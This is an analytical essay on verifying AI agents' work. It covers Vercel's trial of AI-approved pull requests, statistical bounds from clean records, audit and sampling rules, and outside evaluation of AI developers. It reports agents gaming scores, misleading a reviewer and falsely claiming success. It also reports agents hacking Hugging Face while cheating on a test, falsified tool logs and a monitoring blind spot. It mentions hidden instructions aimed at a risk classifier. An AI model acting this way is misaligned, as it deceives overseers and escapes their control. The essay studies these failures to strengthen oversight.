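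Sharkov, who works for a company that sells quality-management software, argues that manufacturers can validate AI tools if they rethink expected results, risk and acceptance criteria. For example, a manufacturer could require a summary to include every reported injury rather than match a reference answer word for word. The FDA has gone further, asking for comments on a "competency-based approach" to medical devices that use generative AI (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

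There is also a good argument that the existing rules already suit agents. Like agents, human programmers vary in the code they write for the same requirement, and even one engineer may write it differently from one day to the next. DO-178C deals with this by requiring verification of what they produce, and a team can verify an agent's code in the same way. Similarly, ISO 26262 doesn't require a tool to be predictable if the team is highly likely to catch its errors.

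This argument works much better for agents that write than for agents that check. An agent's variability mainly affects how much people have to correct when they verify everything it produces, but it affects what reaches the aircraft or the patient when the agent's approval replaces their verification. The rules rightly require much more evidence in the second case, although it may be hard to get for a general-purpose agent.

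Even when the agent only writes, the argument assumes that people can keep up with reviewing its output. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed doubted that people could do so line by line. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch, so a company could follow the required steps while its checks became less effective.

One way to reduce the work of qualifying a tool is to let an agent write the code and have a predictable program check it, much as PyTorch proposes to do with its reviewed verifiers. For Level A aviation software, a tool that writes code nobody verifies needs TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level, but a tool that only replaces one particular check needs TQL-5, the least strict. Qualifying a small checker would therefore take much less work than qualifying the agent, though the checker would cover only part of the verification.

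## How long a record of good work justifies checking less?

Vercel, a web hosting company, used to require a person to approve every change to the code behind its own websites. In April 2026 it reported a trial in which its AI agent approved low-risk changes instead. Vercel sells that agent, so it had an interest in the result, but its report, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026), includes enough figures for outsiders to judge the record.

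The code covers Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, a pull request took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Over half of the human approvals had no comment, and 18% of the pull requests got a cursory approval in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review "was already theater". But the counts don't show whether reviewers who approved without comment had skipped the code or had read it and found nothing wrong.

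Google's language model Gemini reads each change with its title and description and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk. Styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off count as low risk. The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives a label. Whatever the label, a person must review any change to 100 or more files and any change to files with designated owners.

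Vercel tuned the classifier to raise false alarms rather than miss risky changes. It labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, and fewer than 1% of styling and documentation changes. The other 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes get a low-risk label, though the rule on designated owners should catch some of them.

The trial had three phases. At first the labels had no effect, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier's instructions. Then the agent began posting each label with its reasons, and engineers could mark a label as wrong. In the last phase the agent approved low-risk changes itself, although engineers could still ask for a review.

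Vercel decided beforehand to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks of released versions a week, or if the engineers opposed it. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The limit on reverts was loose, however, because programmers rarely revert low-risk changes. Even if applied only to the 671 changes that skipped review, it would have allowed 34 reverts.

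Vercel reverted none of those 671 unreviewed changes and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review (0.39%). This difference doesn't show that skipping review is safer, because two reverts placed at random among all 1,184 changes would both land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The groups may also have differed from the start. The reviewed changes appear to be the 43% of low-risk changes that received a voluntary review, perhaps because the developers were less sure of them.

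Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident, and it reversed a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. One case can't show how often human reviewers miss faults, especially as Vercel doesn't report how many they caught.

Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have used the extra time to look more closely, but the agent's warnings on high-risk changes may also have prompted some of the concerns.

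### What 671 clean changes can rule out

If every change has the same chance *p* of being reverted, the chance that none of *n* changes is reverted is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, a run of 671 clean changes would happen about once in 850 attempts, so Vercel's record is strong evidence against a rate that high. If *p* were 0.1%, such a run would happen about half the time, so we can't tell from the record whether the rate is 0.1% or zero.

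By convention, statisticians often set the upper bound at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a series of operations without a complication. The rule works when *n* is above 30. For Vercel, the 95% upper bound is 3/671, or 0.45%.

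Vercel's own figure of 0.6% is the upper end of a Wilson interval, which is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) when there have been no failures. For a 95% interval *z* is 1.96, which gives 3.84/674.84, or 0.57%. This is higher than the figure from the 3/*n* rule mostly because the Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule puts the whole 5% at the top. An exact calculation with 2.5% at the top gives 0.55%, and the rest of the difference comes from Wilson's approximation. Vercel's figure and the 3/*n* figure are both legitimate, and both are below the 1% safety threshold Vercel had chosen.

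An upper bound on the failure rate can mislead anyone who treats it as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions. Under the break-even rule, if the failure rate were at the upper bound of 0.45%, a $40 review that caught 70% of faults would be worth its cost when a failure would lose more than about $13,000. At the rate for all 1,184 low-risk changes, 0.17%, the loss would have to exceed about $34,000. A team that used the bound could therefore spend reviewers' time on safe changes when riskier ones needed it more.

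The number of clean cases needed rises in proportion to the safety claimed. The table uses the formula for software with no recorded failures from Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). The last column assumes about 230 unreviewed changes a week, Vercel's current pace.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence | Time to reach 95% |
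|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 13 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 250 years |

A record with one failure is still useful, but the failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

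The number of cases matters more than the number of days. Meta's rule of 60 days without an incident covers at most 600 changes by a runbook limited to 10 a day, but up to 120,000 by one allowed 2,000 a day. A record of 600 changes without an incident could rule out an incident rate of 1 in 200, and 120,000 could rule out a rate of 1 in 40,000.

### Why testing can't establish the lowest failure rates

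In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system meets a requirement of no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

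Fixing each bug as it is found and projecting the improvement forward may not save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an experimental program, whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

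They allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. But systems with rare inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer.

Checking the results is likely to be the main obstacle for AI agents. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, but it still has to check which results are correct. At $40 a check, 30,000 checks would cost $1.2 million and support an upper bound on the error rate of only 1 in 10,000.

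Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in the same year, and Ladkin and Littlewood call the two papers "canonical". A clean record gives limited reassurance about a long future. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, 30,000 clean cases leave about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000, and the same holds for any other large number. A team that wants strong confidence that a billion uses will be free of failures therefore needs either several billion clean ones or another kind of evidence, such as a formal proof or a detailed analysis of the design. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that knowledge of a program's internals is usually enough either.

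These limits apply to extreme requirements, and a team should still measure what it can. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a team that follows a standard without measuring reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. For a documentation change, where a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would do little harm, 3,000 clean cases is a practical amount of evidence.

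### How many accepted changes to audit

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm uses random audits to keep its acceptance threshold accurate. A team can also use them for accepted code changes. If a reviewer examines a fixed, randomly chosen share of those changes, the team has a current estimate of how many are faulty.

The table gives the chance that an audit of 1,000 accepted changes picks at least one faulty change. If the audit picks each change with probability *s* and *k* of the changes are faulty, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

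| Share audited | 1 faulty change in 1,000 | 5 faulty | 10 faulty | 50 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

These figures apply only if the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches 70% of faults, a 10% audit is only as effective as a 7% audit that misses none. With ten faulty changes in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one drops from 65% to 52%.

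The audited share also determines how many faulty changes a team is likely to accept before it discovers one. With a 10% audit and a perfect auditor, the team will accept an average of ten faulty changes, up to and including the first one the audit finds. With a 5% audit, it will accept an average of 20. The fault rate affects only how long this takes. A team can therefore set the audit share by deciding how many faults it could tolerate before finding one. If it can tolerate none, it has to check every change before accepting it.

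At $40 per check, auditing 10% of 1,000 changes costs $4,000, compared with $40,000 for checking all of them. But even if all 100 audited changes are sound, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the fault rate. Keeping a 1% bound up to date takes 300 clean audits recent enough to represent the current work. At Vercel's pace, a 10% audit would take 13 weeks to produce that many.

Vercel tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy every week, but Phamous and colleagues describe no random audit of the changes that skipped review. If engineers later examined a random 100 of those 671 changes, they could estimate how many unnoticed faults remained, which the revert count doesn't measure.

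### Going back to full checks

Factories faced the same decision long before AI agents existed. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes H. F. Dodge's plan for production lines. An inspector first examines every item. After a set number of good items in a row, the inspector examines only a fraction of the items that follow, and goes back to examining every item as soon as one is found defective.

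That set number has to be large enough that an unreliable agent would be unlikely to reach it by chance. An agent whose success reports are false 7% of the time, the rate in the customer-service tests described earlier, would still produce ten true reports in a row about half the time, but 100 in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts.

A US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, adds two reasons to return to full inspection: an interruption of more than three working days, and any change in the product's configuration or the stability of production. If an inspector finds a critical defect while sampling, the manufacturer must also inspect everything made since the last item found good. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (2024) keeps most of the military text for civilian use.

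These rules take longer to relax checking than to restore it. An older standard, charted in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, allows reduced inspection after ten consecutive batches without a rejection and withdraws it after one batch fails. Vercel's stopping rules, by contrast, tolerated reverts up to a limit. Some tolerance makes sense for styling changes, where a strict rule would restore full review over a misplaced button.

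Old results also become less informative over time, even if nothing goes wrong. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) presents a method for testing US Army ammunition that takes this into account. The plant normally tests a sample from every lot (production batch). The new method reduces the weight of earlier results by a fifth with each new lot, tested or not. After two skipped lots, the estimated defect rate is unchanged, but the evidence behind it has shrunk by 36%. The plant becomes more likely to test the next lot as the uncertainty grows. At this rate of decay, even a perfect record of many years counts for no more than about five fully tested lots.

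Boarnet and Powell compared their method with an established one in simulations. When quality was steady and good, skipping reduced testing by 51% to 87%, depending on the method and its settings, and there were no bad lots to miss. When quality drifted, with some random variation, skipping reduced testing by 23% to 37%, and the share of bad lots accepted rose from 16.2% to between 16.7% and 19.6%.

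Both methods failed when quality varied from lot to lot without a trend, because a good result on one lot was almost no help in predicting the quality of the next. The plant accepted 30% of bad lots when it tested every lot, but 55% to 85% when it skipped some.

An agent working from one of Meta's runbooks resembles the steady production line. An agent that fixes a typo and redesigns a database on the same day is closer to the erratic line, so its recent good work is a poor reason to skip the next check.

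### What voids a record

All these calculations assume that future work will resemble past work and that the record includes every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the pattern of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The operating history a customer receives would normally omit that mode, since nobody uses it in service. If the customer's own system occasionally produces that input, the software will fail there despite its excellent record.

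#### New models and new tasks

Replacing the model behind an agent changes the system that produced the record, and the size of the effect is hard to predict. In the file reviews described earlier, models differed widely in how often they hid a gap. Most were not successive versions of one model, but the spread is a good reason not to assume that a new version will keep the old error rate. Vercel's record depends on both the model in its classifier and the people and agents who write the code.

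The old record can still provide a starting estimate. A team could run the new model on past tasks with known results, then audit a larger share of the model's live work until it has a new record. Very long records are harder to replace, because few companies are likely to keep the same model for the 2.5 years that Vercel would need to collect 30,000 clean changes.

A shift in the mix of tasks can have the same effect even if the agent stays the same. For example, an agent might fail on 0.1% of documentation changes and 5% of database changes. Over 1,000 jobs, it would fail on one or two if 990 were documentation changes and 10 were database changes, but on about 25 if the jobs were split evenly. Differences this large are plausible, since the stronger desktop agent in Kumar and colleagues' study made far less reliable completion claims after long runs than after short ones.

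Deliberate attacks are also a new kind of input. Someone could hide instructions in a code change to trick Vercel's classifier into labelling it low risk, and a clean record on ordinary changes is no evidence of how often that would work. Vercel removes invisible characters from what the classifier reads and never lets the agent approve changes from unfamiliar authors. Phamous and colleagues say that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would want the low-risk label for a dangerous change.

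#### Faults that appear late or leave no revert

The newest changes in any record have had the least time to fail. At Vercel's current pace, 671 unreviewed changes amount to about three weeks of work. In the translation of Bun described earlier, the team was still counting regressions weeks after merging the code.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, lets AI alone approve 19.2% of its pull requests. As a safeguard, the engineer who releases a change has to watch it in use and be ready to roll it back. This should help with faults that show up immediately, but not with those that appear much later, such as at the end of the financial year.

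Revert counts also miss some faults permanently, so they fall well short of the perfect detection that Ladkin and Littlewood say the statistics require. A team can allow for both late and missed faults by estimating *q*, the share of faults that have led to a revert by the time the team counts reverts. The 95% upper bound on the share of faulty changes among *n* changes is then about 3/(*nq*). If *q* were 40%, Vercel's 671 changes would count as only 268, and the bound would rise from 0.45% to 1.1%. For any *q* below about 45%, the record can't rule out that more than 1% of the unreviewed changes were faulty. Vercel hasn't published an estimate of *q*, and few companies could produce one without an audit.

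#### Different behaviour when a check is likely

A good record may not last after a team stops checking if constant checking kept the work good. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents that had failed were much less likely to claim success when the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Advani suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the customer's ability to check was the reason. If that is right, a team that stops checking removes one of the reasons its record was good.

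Random audits reduce this problem if the team chooses which jobs to examine only after the agent has submitted its report. The jobs should come from live work, because an agent might recognise a staged test. The agent's instructions should also be the same for audited and unaudited jobs. The agent then cannot save its careful work for the jobs that someone will check.

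## What checks apply when AI systems report on the safety of AI development?

A team that lets an agent correct documentation can collect thousands of cases without a problem in a few months. A company that builds leading AI models can't collect that much evidence that a new model is safe, because it releases only a few such models a year and each differs from the last. Even after 20 releases without a disaster, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

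Errors in this work can also stay hidden for longer. If an agent wrongly reports that a new training method has made a model more honest, the developer may release the model partly because of that report. The fault may appear only once the public is using the model, which by then may be helping to build its successor.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be confident in an unsafe model. The paper argues that this could happen because important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success and are hard to supervise. It sets aside cases where an AI system sabotages the research, or where the research fails and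 everyone knows it.

### Where developers already depend on AI judgement

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models give AI systems more credit than a person would, both figures are too high, though a constant bias is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the work.

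In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had already become the constraint on Anthropic's work as Claude wrote more of the code.

Delegation between agents makes the reports harder to trust, because a model may pass on subagents' claims without checking them. Anthropic admits this about Claude Opus 5 in the system card that Smyth and colleagues quote. Suppose a research summary combines one claim from each of ten subagents, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 60%.

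OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tested its security by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. A successful escape is strong evidence of a flaw because an engineer can repeat it, but a report that the agents found no way out is much weaker evidence of safety because it depends on how well they looked.

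Outside investigators have had to rely on agents too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they rated the agents as significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

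### Safety research with a score to check

Agents' research is easiest to verify when researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, unsupported claims and agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their results.

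A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. If the original model scored 40% and the new one 70%, the method had closed half the gap. The program then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% of three gaps would get 33% rather than 43%, and a method that failed to improve on one of the benchmarks would get zero.

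A high score could still be misleading, so Chen and colleagues added further checks:

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | The method works only on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve | The top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten behaviours |
| Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in simulated conversations | The method improves test scores but not behaviour in conversation | The chosen method did better for almost every behaviour and length of conversation |
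| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The method works only on small models | The improvement remained |
| Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | The method makes the model less capable | The program disqualified any method that caused a clear decline |

The Petri results are especially useful because Chen and colleagues did not use them to choose methods. They had picked the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark from among the leading methods, so that score was no longer a completely fresh test of it.

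They also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved a score by two points, the highest-scoring one would appear about five points better than it was.

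Some agents tried to exploit this. An AI monitor examined all 1,601 attempts and caught cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a final result.

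The true number could be higher, because the 39 are only the attempts that the monitor caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model reviewed their code before each run and confirmed the flagged cases, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

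In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on Petri's tests, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test.

### Research without an answer key

Few open research questions come with a way to score the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results in detail. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect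 changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misreported their experiments, but the agents drew conclusions that the experiments didn't support. In the work on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Comparing the paper with the transcript would not have exposed the error, because the agent had run the experiments as described.

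AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses. One reviewer, an agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one. The AI reviewers also buried the most serious objections among minor ones, and the agents under review responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

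Another AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A developer can avoid this by deciding before the work starts which reviews will count and requiring the agent to report all of them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the same problems appeared. They suggest that the method could be repeated with stronger models, but each review takes an expert days, so reviewing everything agents produce would take a lot of expert time.

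The two studies give developers reason to check different kinds of safety claims in different ways. If an agent reports that a training method reduces deception on a set of tests, someone can rerun the tests and try new ones. But nobody has a complete list of dangerous behaviours to test for, so if the agent reports that none remain, an expert has to judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

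### Making the argument for safety explicit

A safety case is one way to organise that judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The writer of a safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see what evidence each part of the argument depends on.

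For example, a developer might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company, arguing that the model can't reach the internet, that monitoring would detect an attempt, and that someone would stop the run in time. The evidence might be the results of attempted break-outs, the share of planted violations that the monitor caught, and records of how quickly staff responded to alerts. If a reviewer found that an agent had invented the detection rate, they would know which part of the argument had failed.

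OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

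The guidelines propose several checks, according to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the safety case is valid.

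These rules would make it harder to approve a run just because an agent's summary sounded reassuring. Their effect depends largely on whether the dissenting author has the time and access to examine the evidence behind the summary. The guidelines also leave a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

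### Records that an agent can't alter

A safety case is only as reliable as the records behind it. METR found falsified tool records in some transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, so records that an agent can alter are not independent evidence of what it did. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can change a saved entry.

Write-once storage doesn't ensure that an entry was true when it was recorded. If an agent can write to the log directly, or alter a tool's output before the system records it, the storage will preserve the false version. The program that makes the record therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it.

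The record also has to be complete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

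### Outside evaluators since September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Both have since announced arrangements on different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms. Apollo's are among the most detailed:

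| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Mainly with employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
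| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Objecting to limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could stop false rumours from reaching the public, but it could also block a true account of a problem that left no other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

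METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed to cover. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

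Outside evaluators may also have financial ties to the company they examine, and an evaluator that wants more contracts has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against combining such assessments with other significant business.

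### Could internal checks be enough?

The best evidence for outside verification is that two visiting researchers found new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, even though OpenAI knew the system far better than they did. Outsiders also have less to lose if a release is late, while the developer's staff may be under pressure to finish. Much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people who have no say in the decision.

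OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for layered protection. Isolation, monitoring and training for good behaviour all reduce the risk, so if one fails, another may prevent the harm. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Internal committees can examine these decisions. OpenAI relies most on isolation during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave.

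OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision shows that internal reviewers can block a commercially important release, but we can't tell from it how many faults they have missed in other models.

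Outside checks can also be slow. By the time METR and Redwood published their summary, ten weeks after finishing their review, OpenAI had already expanded the monitoring system and resumed training. Apollo's assessment will take four months, whereas OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. If every model had to wait that long, releases would be much slower. Developers also worry that an evaluator could take what they learn to a competitor.

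Much of this delay is avoidable if evaluators work alongside the developer from the start rather than arriving just before release. They can also examine monitoring systems and approval procedures that carry over between models. For the largest decisions, some delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose waiting for an outside review costs $500 million, and the reviewers would catch half of the serious faults that internal checks missed. If 1% of models had such a fault, the review would be worth its cost when the average loss from one exceeded $100 billion. If 10% did, the threshold would be $10 billion.

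Those losses fall on other people as well as the developer. The calculation also depends on how many serious faults remain after internal review, and no developer has published a reliable estimate of that number. Outside evaluators could start to estimate it by re-examining a random sample of the safety claims that a developer's internal reviewers had accepted.
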